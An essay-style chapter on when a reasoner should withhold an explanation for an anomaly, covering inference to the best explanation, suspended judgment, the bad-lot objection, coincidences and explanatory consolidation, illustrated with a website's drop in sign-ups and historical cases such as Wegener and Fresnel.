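# When a Reasoner Should Decline to Infer an Explanation

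## What it means to decline an explanation

A reasoner declines an explanation when it does not name a cause for a fact that seems to need one. Doctors do this when they order another test, and detectives do it when they keep a case open. Philosophers of science have written a great deal about when a good explanation deserves belief. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have also written a great deal about when to leave a question open. Both questions now matter in practice because people constantly ask language models (the programs behind chatbots) why something happened.

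A hypothetical website usually gets about 30 sign-ups on a Tuesday. One Tuesday it gets only 20, and the owner wants to know why. The sign-up form may have broken for some visitors, or there may have been a public holiday in a country where many visitors live. The number may also be low by chance, as daily counts sometimes are. Or the explanation may be something she hasn't thought of.

### The terms

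The low count is an anomaly, an observation that departs from what the reasoner expected. "Why did sign-ups fall on Tuesday?" is a why-question, a request for the explanation of a fact. Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, trace the link between the two to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who regarded a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, calls a question sound when it has a true answer. The owner's question is sound only if sign-ups really fell and there is a true account of why.

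Suppose she tries the form on her phone and it hangs. She may now conclude that the form was broken, because that would explain the fall better than anything else she has thought of. This is inference to the best explanation, or abduction, which means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Igor Douven gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and someone has just seen them jogging together, so you conclude that they made up. The evidence does not logically guarantee this conclusion, and one more fact can undo it. If you learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, the jog is no longer much evidence that they are friends again.

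The owner can also spread her confidence over the possibilities without settling on any. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and Bayes' rule gives the credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence in H before seeing the evidence (the prior), P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true (the likelihood), and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that sign-ups arrive independently at a steady average of 30, so about 3.5% of Tuesdays bring 20 or fewer. Suppose also that nine Tuesdays in ten are ordinary, that the form breaks on one Tuesday in fifty, and that a broken form leads to a count this low half the time. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.035, or about 0.03, for an ordinary Tuesday and 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, for a broken form.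 Before she touches her phone, the owner should therefore think chance about three times as probable as a broken form. The broken form would make the low count much less surprising, but the hypothesis that best accounts for a fact in this way need not be the most probable one.

"Something not on the list" is called the catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the explanations listed so far is true. Adding it makes the list cover every possibility. But nobody can say how many sign-ups to expect on a day when "something else" happened, so it is unclear what likelihood to put into Bayes' rule.

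Suspended judgment is a considered neutral stance on a question. Friedman stresses that this takes more than a lack of belief. The owner who has looked at the evidence on why the website's sign-ups fell and left the question open has suspended judgment, while someone who has never heard of the website simply has no belief about it.

Abstention, by contrast, depends on a system's output. A system abstains when it responds by declining to give any of the requested answers. Either can happen without the other, because a person can suspend judgment without saying so, and a program can print "I don't know" regardless of its internal state. The term is used mostly for language models. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. They then train it by reward, which means that people or other programs score the model's answers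 and the training makes answers of the high-scoring kind more likely.

### Five situations in which naming a cause would be a mistake

A low count may be due to chance alone. If a site averages 30 on Tuesdays and nothing ever goes wrong, a count of 20 or lower still turns up about once in 28 Tuesdays, so an owner who names a cause each time will be wrong nearly twice a year. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has a medical version of the problem, which Cross and Roelofsen retell in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Suppose that untreated syphilis leads to paresis, a late complication, in some patients and not in others, purely by chance. If ten people have untreated syphilis and only John develops paresis, van Fraassen would reject the question of why John did and the other nine did not, because nothing about John made him more likely to develop it. But if someone asks why John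 developed it and Bill and Sarah did not, and those two never had syphilis, there is a good answer. For van Fraassen, a why-question always comes with a set of alternatives, and it isn't definite until the questioner has fixed them. On the website, "why 20 and not the usual 30?" may have no answer, while "why 20 and not 2,000?" surely has one.

The question may rest on a false assumption. Suppose the counting script crashed at four in the afternoon and ten more people signed up that evening, as usual. Sign-ups never fell, so every explanation of the fall is wrong, however plausible. The owner needs a corrective answer, which Cross and Roelofsen define as one that denies something the question presupposes. Willard-Kyle goes further in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, arguing that one should not inquire into a question without knowing that it has a true answer. On this view, a detective should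 not ask who committed the murder without enough evidence to know that there was a murder. That sounds strict for the owner, who rarely knows for certain that her counter works, but she can still inquire into whether it works, because that question certainly has an answer.

Sometimes the evidence does not separate the candidate explanations. A holiday in Brazil and a form that fails only in its Portuguese version would both cut sign-ups from Brazil and leave most other countries alone, so the owner cannot tell which happened by sorting the missing sign-ups by country. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives an example from the history of chemistry. A burning object goes out when someone puts it in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning is combination with oxygen predicts this. So does the rival theory that a burning object releases a substance called phlogiston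 into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no air to take it up. The two theories contradict each other, but the experiment does not favor either one. Philosophers also discuss a much more serious problem, underdetermination, in which no evidence that anyone could ever get would favor one rival over another. The owner does not face that problem, because she can get more evidence by filling in the Portuguese form herself.

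All the candidate explanations may be poor. Suppose the form works every time she tries it, in every language, and the only holiday that Tuesday was in a country that sends her a handful of visitors a week. Suppose too that her counts normally hardly vary, so chance is unlikely to produce a count as low as 20. The holiday might still be her best explanation by far without being a good one. Van Fraassen calls this danger "the best of a bad lot", where every candidate explanation is false, so the best one is false too. In a case like this, the owner should put most of her confidence in the catch-all, even though one candidate is clearly ahead of the others.

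Finally, decisive evidence may be about to arrive. It is four o'clock, the form has hung twice on the owner's phone, and at six the hosting company will send a log of every failed submission. She already has decent evidence and might well be right if she made up her mind now, but she loses almost nothing by waiting. McGrath's *Being Neutral* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. You have had suspicious skin spots several times, and they have always tested negative for cancer. Now there are new spots. You have good but not definitive reason to think them benign, and a definitive test result will come in a few days. It seems reasonable to hold off judging because you will soon have better evidence, and this reason has little to do with how strong your present evidence is.

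### Asserting and proposing

The owner can still think about causes. A reasoner can decline to assert that an explanation is true and still propose it as worth testing.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, from whom the word "abduction" seems to come, described something close to proposing. In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be a matter of course if A were true, and concludes that "there is reason to suspect that A is true". As Dellsén points out, that is a weak conclusion at best. Oxygen and phlogiston both fit this schema, and so do the owner's broken form and her Brazilian holiday. Most readers today think Peirce was describing how people come up with hypotheses, not how they should decide which one to believe. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, meant a much stronger inference, to the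 truth of the hypothesis, which one may draw only after rejecting the alternatives.

Dellsén suggests that picking a theory to investigate further takes rather little support, whereas reasonably high confidence that a theory is true may come only after a long time, or never. The best hypothesis to test need not be the most probable one. On the made-up numbers above, chance was about three times as probable as a broken form. The owner should still check the form first, because the check takes two minutes and a broken form will keep losing sign-ups until someone repairs it.

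A good reply to her question could therefore be "I don't know why sign-ups fell, but I would check the form first." The reply "The form was broken, so check it" would also lead her to check the form. Unlike the first reply, it asserts a cause, so it is wrong if she finds the form working.

Proposals can be harmful. If the counting script crashed, a list of causes to investigate will waste the owner's afternoon, and it is better to propose checking the script. People may also come to believe a proposed explanation without any new evidence. Douven's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate how likely the event was. Those experiments concerned the likelihood of the event, not of the explanation, so they bear on this risk only indirectly, but they suggest that having an explanation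 in mind can distort a person's estimates.

### The main views

Harman holds that a reasoner may infer the best of the explanations they have considered. Peter Lipton and Alan Musgrave also require that the best explanation be good enough. Theo Kuipers would let the reasoner conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Van Fraassen denies that explaining the evidence well makes a theory more likely to be true. Standard Bayesians update their credences by Bayes' rule and give explanation no separate role. Lipton thought explanatory considerations should guide Bayesians' choice of priors and, where needed, likelihoods.

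Philosophers also disagree about what suspended judgment is. Friedman holds that a person suspends judgment on a question exactly when they are inquiring into it, at least in the sense of being open to information that would settle it. McGrath thinks philosophers have conflated several things, and he distinguishes putting off a judgment from intentionally not making one and from being too unsure to believe either way. Some philosophers identify suspended judgment with a middling credence, and others with a belief about one's own position, such as the belief that one does not know. *Suspension and Scepticism* (2026) challenges the assumption, common in recent debates, that suspending judgment requires a distinctive mental state.

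Another group of views is based on the consequences of mistakes. Schroeder (2008), in *Stakes, Withholding, and the Subject-Sensitivity of 'Knows'*, argues that there is reason to withhold belief when believing something false would be worse than failing to believe something true. Shuttle engineers are in this position when they can wait for more research before trusting a new alloy. A similar view about answers is that a person or a machine should give one only when its probability of being right is above a threshold, which depends on the reward for a right answer, the penalty for a wrong one and any reward for abstaining.

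## When nothing calls for an explanation

A threshold for answering makes sense only when the question has a correct answer. Some why-questions have none, and a reasoner who knows this can say so instead of just saying "I don't know".

### Rejecting the question

Suppose two atoms of the same radioactive element sit side by side, and one decays at noon while the other stays intact. Standard quantum physics gives both atoms the same chance of decaying in any given hour and allows no hidden difference between them that could have determined which one decayed. A reasoner who accepts this should reject the question of why one atom decayed and not the other, rather than suspend judgment on it. Suspending judgment ignores what they already know and treats the question like that of who wrote an unsigned letter, which has an answer nobody has found yet. They may then spend years looking for a difference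 that the physics they accept rules out.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, sets out when such a rejection is right. Besides its set of alternatives, a why-question has a topic (the fact that the questioner asks about) and a relevance relation (the sort of reason the questioner wants, such as an earlier event or a motive). The question presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one reason of the right sort is true. It "arises" when the theories and information that the people in the conversation accept imply the first two presuppositions and do not rule out the third. The question about the atoms fails the last condition, but it does arise for a physicist who accepts one of the rival theories on which the atoms differ in some hidden way.

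Under these conditions, the website owner can ask why sign-ups fell only if her background implies that they fell. The background only has to allow for a cause, so she can ask the question even if she thinks the fall was probably due to chance.

Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb are less permissive in *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*. They keep close to Willard-Kyle's rule about knowing that a question has a true answer, and add that your information must not already supply that answer. In the version they prefer, what you know need only logically entail that there is a true answer. In one of their examples, Xander knows that Willow will read exactly one of three novels, but he neglects the third and wonders which of the other two it will be. An owner who asks "Was it the form or the holiday?" makes the same mistake if it may have been chance. She should first ask whether anything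 special happened.

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger thought that people are often in no position to know whether a why-question has an answer. If he was right, the strict version would forbid much ordinary inquiry, though Willard-Kyle and colleagues also offer looser versions, such as one that requires only that an answer probably exists. Van Fraassen's rule seems better for deciding what to ask, but the strict rule is more useful for answering, because someone answering should not choose between two causes before establishing that there was a cause.

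### What makes a fact call for an explanation

An improbable outcome doesn't always call for an explanation. Baras and Na'aman (2022), in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, note that their readers had no reason to expect an abstract of exactly 190 words, yet nobody finds that number surprising. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, compares two normal-looking dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other lands 5555555555. A fair die has the same probability of producing either sequence, about one in 60 million, but only the fives seem to need an explanation.

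Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that a fact is surprising, not just improbable, when it is unlikely given what we assume about the circumstances and when some rival assumption, not too implausible to begin with, would make it highly probable. Suppose that one die in a million is loaded so that it always lands on five. A loaded die is certain to produce ten fives in ten throws, and a fair one has a one in 60 million chance, so after ten fives the die is about 60 times as likely to be loaded as fair. Somebody could also have rigged a die to produce 1642346124, but a cheat could have picked any of 60 million sequences. If one die in a million is rigged to follow a randomly chosen sequence, only one in 60 trillion is rigged to follow this one, so after the throws the probability of cheating is still about one in a million.

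Baras finds two accounts in Horwich's definition and rejects both. On the first, a fact calls for an explanation because it casts doubt on our assumptions. Baras thinks this gets the order wrong. In his view, when a die lands on five ten times in a row, we doubt that it is fair because the result seems to need a cause, and a fair die would leave it without one. On the second, a fact calls for an explanation because a rival hypothesis would make it probable. If any rival counts, even a demon who wants the rolls to come out 1642346124, then every sequence calls for an explanation. Counting only reasonably probable rivals gives the right results, but Bayes' rule already gives them, so the idea of "calling for an explanation" adds nothing.

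In *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), Harker objects that the definition doesn't fit what people find surprising. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that the die is fair, and it then lands on five ten times in a row. You would probably be more astonished than without the oracle, even though no rival hypothesis is left. Baras replies that you should still attribute the fives to chance. An event can therefore feel surprising without giving you a reason to expect a cause.

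Baras goes further in *Calling for Explanation* (2022), arguing that philosophers should give up the idea that some facts have a special property of calling for an explanation. Philosophers can instead use ordinary induction and Bayesian reasoning to judge when to expect an explanation. When a coin alternates between heads and tails for 97 tosses, people expect a cause because they have learned from experience that natural constraints and human meddling often produce simple patterns.

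Bhogal (2024), in a review of *Calling for Explanation*, doubts that experience can teach us which patterns call for explanation. He thinks every simple run of coin tosses he has seen was due to chance. And if scientists look for causes behind patterns because the patterns seem to need them, their record of finding causes already depends on the judgment it is supposed to justify. His main example is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 degrees above absolute zero, in every direction. Older versions of the Big Bang theory could explain this only by assuming very specific starting conditions. Physicists found that unsatisfying, though a random-looking spread of temperatures would not have troubled them. Their dissatisfaction helped motivate the theory of cosmic inflation.

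This dispute matters little for the website owner, because she has records of ordinary Tuesdays and some idea of how often forms break. She can follow Horwich's recipe as an application of Bayes' rule, whatever she thinks about special properties. Bhogal's objection has more force in cosmology, where we have no records of past universes.

Some disagreements about what calls for an explanation arise because people mean different things by the phrase. Huw Price argues that the extremely orderly state of the early universe calls for an explanation, and Craig Callender denies it, but Baras shows that they are mostly talking past each other. Price means that physicists should try to explain that state, while Callender means that a theory is not worse for leaving it unexplained. Both could be right, just as the owner can check her form while thinking that chance is more likely.

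### Coincidences

The older philosophical view is that the parts of a coincidence have independent causes. Owens (1992) defends a version of it in *Causes and Coincidences*. For example, if you meet an old enemy on a cruise and neither of you knew the other's plans, the causes of your booking have nothing to do with the causes of theirs.

Lando (2017), in *Coincidence and Common Cause*, argues that the parts of a coincidence may share a cause. In her example, a boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces from one balcony to another. Each balcony has a grand piano, and the ball strikes the high A on both. One throw caused both notes, but it is a coincidence that they match. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, thinks the example is flawed because hitting one key helped send the ball to the other. In his version, a toy airplane breaks in two on the way up and each half lands on an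 A.

It is harder to say why the match lacks an explanation. Lando suggests this is because an A on one piano doesn't make an A on the other more probable. Bhogal replies in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* that it sometimes would, because the high A is at one end of the keyboard, and a ball that hit the other end of the first piano might not have been able to reach the high A on the second. The example still seriously weakens the older view, even without an agreed replacement.

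An event can have an explanation under one description but not under another. Suppose the same company hosts a website owner's site and her friend's, and an outage cuts sign-ups on both. Both sites end the day with exactly 20 sign-ups. The outage explains why both counts fell but not why they are equal, and the owner need not look for a reason for the match.

In a 1989 study, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller defined a coincidence more loosely, as a surprising conjunction of events that people see as meaningfully related although no causal connection is apparent. They thought that a great many coincidences have hidden causes. Others happen simply because there are enough opportunities for them. Their "law of truly large numbers", quoted in teaching materials from the statistics course CHANCE, holds that almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough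 sample.

### A thousand ordinary days

Suppose the owner tracks some daily figure for 1,000 days and nothing special ever happens. The days are independent, and the figure varies around its mean in the bell-shaped pattern that statisticians call a normal distribution. They measure the spread in standard deviations, and a value lands more than three of these from the mean, in either direction, with probability 0.0027. For any one day that is about one chance in 370. Over the whole period:

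Expected number of such days = 1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7

Probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^1000 ≈ 0.93

So she should expect two or three days that look like anomalies, and it would be mildly odd if she had none. A dashboard with 20 independent figures gives her as many chances of a false alarm in 50 days. If she picks out the worst day in the record and asks what went wrong, she will very likely be trying to explain noise. For the same reason, experimenters can use series of random numbers to test whether a person or a language model invents causes.

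It matters a great deal whether the owner chose the day beforehand. Baras imagines writing a jumbled string of 20 digits in a notebook and then getting exactly that string from rolls of a die. The string would mean nothing by itself, but because it was written down first, the result seems to call for an explanation. Similarly, if the owner had named the day of her redesign in advance and that day came out three standard deviations low, the relevant probability would be one in 370, not 93%.

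The more days she searches, the more extreme a value must be to count as an anomaly. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 days to 5%, she should react only to values more than about four standard deviations from the mean. A day six standard deviations out would still be remarkable, since the chance of even one in 1,000 days is about one in 500,000. Ten days beyond three standard deviations would also be suspicious, because chance produces that many in only about one in 2,000 such records. These figures assume that the noise is normal and independent. Real traffic often has more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, and one extreme day can make the next more likely to be extreme.

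### "It was chance" is a claim

When the owner says "there's no particular reason", she could mean three things. The first is that nothing special happened. Each of the ten missing visitors had a reason for not signing up, such as a flat battery or a sick child, but the reasons were unrelated. Baras calls an account that just lists such facts a "highly conjunctive explanation". Even someone who believes that everything has an explanation can accept that a low count has only this kind of explanation.

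Alternatively, she could mean that there was a cause but she will never identify it. Perhaps she knows that something blocked the form for four hours, but the hosting company has deleted the error log. It still makes sense to ask what blocked it, even though she can't find out. Baras gives the example of a die that lands 3535353535 and then falls into the ocean. Nobody will ever examine the die, but that is no reason to think the sequence was luck.

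Or she could mean that she can't tell whether there was a special cause. This is the only case in which she should suspend judgment on whether there was one. If nothing special happened, she should reject the question and leave the site alone. If a lost log hides a real fault, she should say that something broke, though she can't say what, and add better logging.

People often conclude that there was no cause because they failed to find one. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* describes coincidences as events that people ascribe to chance because their search for a cause "has not produced anything more plausible than mere chance". That conclusion may be well supported if the search was thorough, but it means very little if they searched for only five minutes.

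Chance is also a hypothesis she can check. On the figures used earlier, it implies that Tuesday counts scatter around 30 and that the missing sign-ups are spread over the day. Suppose instead that sign-ups were normal except between noon and four, when ten people usually sign up and this time nobody did. The total is still 20, which chance would produce fairly often, but the probability of no sign-ups in a period when she expects ten is about one in 22,000. She would have noticed a gap at other times too, but even if there were 50 equally unlikely gaps to notice, the probability of finding one would be only about one in 440.

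Evidence against chance does not necessarily support the first alternative explanation that comes to mind. Bhogal describes John Arbuthnot, an eighteenth-century doctor who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. If either sex were equally likely to lead in any year, the probability of boys leading in all 82 would be about one in 4.8 trillion trillion. Arbuthnot was right to reject chance, but he credited divine providence. The modern explanation is that evolution favors roughly equal numbers of males and females at sexual maturity, and because more boys die young, more are born.

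### Closing a question too early

Even a reasoner who is good at recognizing coincidences will sometimes mistake a real pattern for one. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that Africa and South America had once formed a single landmass. Their coastlines fit together, and fossils of the same small reptile, Mesosaurus, are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists thought the fit was accidental, or denied that it was close, and explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. They also objected that nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. Most of them did not accept Wegener's claim until the 1960s, after surveys showed the sea floor spreading outward from mid-ocean ridges.

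Smaller coincidences have mattered too. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that a doctor injured during an autopsy had symptoms like those of the patients on his ward (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007, *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*). Without that observation, he might not have developed his theory of contagion.

But taking every pattern seriously can also lead to mistakes. Discover's *Just a Coincidence?* describes a formula that excited astronomers in the nineteenth century. Take the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, add 4 to each and divide by 10, and you get roughly the planets' distances from the sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. The formula has no known physical basis, and it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the true figure is about 30. It can be hard to tell a coincidence from a pattern that has a cause. The moon turns on its axis in exactly the time it takes to go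 around the Earth, which looks like another coincidence, but the Earth's gravity slowed the moon's rotation until the two periods matched.

The geologists' mistake was partly to confuse two conclusions. The lack of a known force was a reason to say that nobody could yet identify the cause, but it was much weaker evidence that there was no cause. They also had several matches to account for, since the coastlines and the fossils both matched across the same two continents. *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences* points out that one match between unrelated things is fairly easy to explain by the number of pairs available to compare, but independent matches that all concern the same pair are far harder to explain that way.

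The owner can reject a question now and take it up again later, because on van Fraassen's account a question that doesn't arise against today's background may arise against tomorrow's. She can write "probably chance" beside Tuesday's count and keep the record. If the next two Tuesdays also bring 20 sign-ups or fewer, chance would produce that pair only about once in 800 times, and this time she will have picked the days in advance.

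## Accepting the best explanation only if it is good enough

Suppose the next two Tuesdays are as low as the first, so the website owner stops blaming chance and looks for a cause. The best one she can think of may still be wrong, and philosophers disagree about what else she needs before she is justified in believing it.

### Generating and selecting

Harman's 1965 rule requires the winning hypothesis to explain the evidence better than "any other hypothesis". Nobody could follow this literally, because nobody can compare a hypothesis with every possible rival, so Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, takes Harman to mean every other hypothesis that someone has formulated. Lipton divided the inference into two steps, in which the reasoner first generates some candidate explanations and then selects the best one.

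By the early twentieth century, for example, doctors knew that smokers got lung cancer more often than other people. As Dellsén recounts, one possible explanation was that smoking causes cancer, and another was coincidence. The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed a third, that developing cancer causes an unconscious irritation that leads people to smoke. Most scientists eventually chose the first.

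Lipton called the better explanation the "lovelier" one. An explanation's loveliness is its overall balance of merits, such as covering many different facts, assuming few kinds of things and fitting what people already know. Loveliness differs from likeliness, the probability that the explanation is true, but Lipton thought lovelier explanations are generally likelier too.

The owner goes through both steps in a few minutes. She thinks of three possible causes, a faulty form, a run of foreign holidays and a new competitor, and selects the form because it freezes on her phone. She may have compared the three correctly and still have left the real cause off her list.

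### The bad lot

Van Fraassen made this worry into an argument in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Inference to the best explanation selects the best of the hypotheses that people have actually put forward.
2. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than false.
3. The best of a set can be more likely true than false only if the set is more likely than not to contain the truth.
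4. Comparing the members of the set with one another gives no reason to think that it contains the truth.
5. So finding the best explanation in a set does not by itself justify believing it.

The third step holds because the set contains the truth if the best hypothesis is true, so the best hypothesis can't be more probable than the claim that the set contains the truth. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the real cause is on her list, and that the form is three times as probable as the other two candidates together. The form's probability is then three quarters of 60%, or 45%, so it is probably not the cause even though it is much more probable than the other candidates on the list.

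The argument depends most on the fourth step, which is a modest claim. The owner may still have some other reason to trust her list, such as long experience with websites.

Van Fraassen also argued for a much bolder conclusion, that our best theory is probably false. He believed that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence at least as well. These theories disagree with each other, so most of them are false, and if we know nothing else that bears on whether our best theory is true, we should treat it as a random member of the group. But anyone who thinks that simplicity or a good fit with background knowledge is evidence of truth will reject the assumption that we know nothing else. It is also much more plausible that there are many equally good unknown theories about the structure of matter than about a sign-up form.

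### Darwin's missing rival

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) offers historical evidence that reasoners really do choose from bad lots of explanations. It describes scientists who accepted the best theory they had when nobody had yet thought of a better one. One was Charles Darwin, who in 1868 proposed a theory of heredity called pangenesis. It held that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, so a parent's body shapes the child's. Later biologists held that parent and child are alike because both grow from the same line of hereditary material, which the rest of the body does not produce. On Stanford's account, this idea never occurred to Darwin.

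Stanford argues by induction that because careful scientists of the past repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too. The argument is stronger the more closely the present case resembles the past ones. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, rejects the conclusion for the atomic theory of matter because he thinks any real alternative would explain the evidence very badly. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, adds that old explanations often survive. Newton's account of the planets' motions still counts as correct, although physicists now derive it as a limiting case of general relativity.

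These replies limit the induction but don't remove it. Biologists in 1868 knew almost nothing about the material basis of heredity, and surprises are to be expected in a field like that. The owner can apply Stanford's historical approach to her own records by checking how often earlier drops turned out to have causes she hadn't listed.

### Does the objection blame the wrong thing?

In *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, Schupbach (2013) argues that van Fraassen faults a form of inference for failing to do something it was never meant to do. He compares this form of inference with modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained" to "the street is wet". If it did not rain, the conclusion may be false, but nobody blames the rule. Schupbach thinks a list of false candidate explanations is a bad input in the same way, and that a form of inference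 should be judged by how well it does with good inputs.

Dellsén answers in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* with a case adapted from van Fraassen. You hear scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You have thought of three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The premises are true, since you did hear the noises and the prank is the best of the three explanations. Yet the prank is very improbable, because you have overlooked the possibility of a mouse. Modus ponens never leads from true premises to an improbable conclusion, so Schupbach's comparison fails.

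Schupbach also suggests that the material is good only if the list contains a true hypothesis. Dellsén replies that some terrible inferences would pass that test. Suppose a source has made ten guesses and nine were wrong. If one of the ten has to be true, it must be the tenth, but nine wrong guesses are not a good reason to trust the source.

Dellsén has the stronger argument here, though Schupbach usefully suggests in passing that people may infer the best explanation only when they are already convinced that the true one is on their list. If so, the inference has an unstated premise, and van Fraassen can ask what justifies it.

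Lipton had two arguments of his own for dismissing the objection. In one, he compared a hypothesis with its denial, which together cover every possibility. Suppose you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all this, while its denial explains none of it. But as Dellsén points out, a denial hardly ever explains anything, so almost any explanation would beat its denial, including the one about the living cheese.

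Lipton's other argument started from a premise his opponents accept, that scientists are good at ranking theories. He argued that this requires their background theories to be largely true. Those theories came from earlier rounds of generating and selecting theories, so scientists must also be good at generating true ones. Dellsén replies that "good at ranking" is ambiguous. Scientists can rank theories correctly by the evidence they have even if their background theories are false. Ranking theories by their closeness to the truth would require true background theories, but nobody should grant that scientists can reliably rank them this way. Wegener's opponents arguably judged their evidence about the continents correctly and still ranked the wrong theory first.

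### A minimum standard

Most defenders of inference to the best explanation have tried to repair it. Lipton and Musgrave required the best explanation to be good enough, but neither worked out what counts as good enough. The obvious proposal is to require a minimum level of loveliness, but Dellsén raises three objections to this in *Explanatory Consolidation*.

The first problem with requiring a minimum level of loveliness is that nobody can measure loveliness on an absolute scale. Astronomers could see that the sun-centered model of the solar system was simpler than the earth-centered one. But to apply a minimum, they would have needed to score each model's simplicity separately, on a scale that also covers theories as different as the law of supply and demand. Dellsén knows of nobody who has tried to define such a scale.

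A fixed minimum standard also conflicts with how scientists behave. If a new theory explains more than a theory they already firmly accept, it must meet any minimum that the old theory met. On this view, scientists should accept the new theory at once, but they often hold back for years.

Finally, no choice of minimum is sensible. If the minimum is so high that no unconceived alternative could be lovelier than a theory that reaches it, comparing candidates is pointless. If it is lower, a theory can reach it while a lovelier one remains unconceived, which the condition was supposed to prevent.

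Meeting a low standard of plausibility isn't enough to justify believing the best explanation you have thought of, as a case of Davey's shows. You share an apartment with two roommates and are angry with one of them. You wake up to a filthy kitchen and at once blame that roommate, without considering the other. Any roommate sometimes makes a mess, so your explanation is plausible enough, and you have thought of no rival, but you still aren't justified in believing it. Requiring a minimum number of candidates would not help, since an angry person could think of seven explanations and still miss the obvious one, that the other roommate did it.

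Schupbach suggests in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* that the best explanation is sometimes "one of these", without specifying which. Parkinson's disease can result from a single gene variant, from exposure to pesticides or other chemicals, or from several such factors together. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient's genes or history should not name a specific cause. This is good advice for choosing between known causes, but if every candidate is false, "one of these" is false too.

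To decide between bold and cautious answers, Schupbach uses a measure of explanatory goodness that he defends with David Glass:

Goodness of H = log [ P(E | H) × √P(H) / P(E) ]

A hypothesis does well if it makes the evidence probable, and the square root penalizes it for being improbable to begin with, though less heavily than Bayes' rule does. The made-up numbers from the first low Tuesday show what this means. P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so only the rest matters:

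Broken form: 0.5 × √0.02 ≈ 0.07

Ordinary Tuesday: 0.035 × √0.9 ≈ 0.03

One or the other: 0.045 × √0.92 ≈ 0.04

The broken form scores higher than chance, although chance was about three times as probable on the same numbers. So even if philosophers agreed on a scale of explanatory goodness, a high score would not be enough to justify belief.

### How the wave theory of light earned acceptance

Dellsén himself proposes that a hypothesis becomes good enough over time. His main example is the theory of light that Augustin Fresnel put forward between 1815 and 1818. At the time, most physicists accepted Isaac Newton's view that light is a stream of particles. Fresnel argued that it is a wave that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. His theory explained how light bends around the edges of objects. It also had the strange consequence that a round disk's shadow should have a bright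 spot in the middle. François Arago looked for the spot and found it, which the particle theory could not explain.

By 1819 even critics of the wave theory admitted that it was the better explanation. On the two-step model, physicists should have believed it then. But the Scottish physicist David Brewster still insisted in 1837 that it should serve "only as a temporary auxiliary". Among other things, he objected that no available theory explained why nitric acid gas absorbs some wavelengths of light and not others. Other leading British scientists accepted the theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and by the early 1840s almost everyone had.

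Dellsén calls what happened in between explanatory consolidation, and makes it the third step of the inference. In this step, the reasoner asks why a hypothesis is the best anyone has thought of. The optimistic explanation is that no better hypothesis is possible, and the pessimistic one is that a better hypothesis is possible but nobody has thought of it yet. One of the two must be true, so this second comparison can't suffer from a bad lot. When a new theory has just defeated an accepted one, the pessimistic explanation looks stronger, because scientists have just learned that they had been missing a better theory.

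Two kinds of information can reverse this. One is further evidence that the hypothesis explains, because any rival would have to explain it too. After the 1919 eclipse expeditions, for example, a rival to general relativity also had to account for the bending of starlight near the sun. The other is the failure of attempts to find a better hypothesis. If one exists and people can think of it, somebody should eventually do so. Failure to find one therefore becomes significant evidence only after many serious attempts. The hypothesis is good enough once the optimistic explanation is clearly the better of the two.

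The history gives stronger support to Dellsén's claim that physicists accepted the wave theory of light late than to his explanation of the delay. Brewster complained that the theory left known results unexplained, which is a reason to doubt a theory even for someone who never thinks about unknown rivals. Davey reads him as also inferring that a better theory must exist. But Dellsén names no rival theories that physicists tried and failed to build in the 1820s, so it is hard to tell how much failed searches contributed to acceptance. Strictly speaking, the optimistic explanation was false when physicists accepted the wave theory, because James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory later improved on it. Dellsén usually describes the conclusion of such an inference as "probably, approximately true", and this case shows why he needs the word "approximately".

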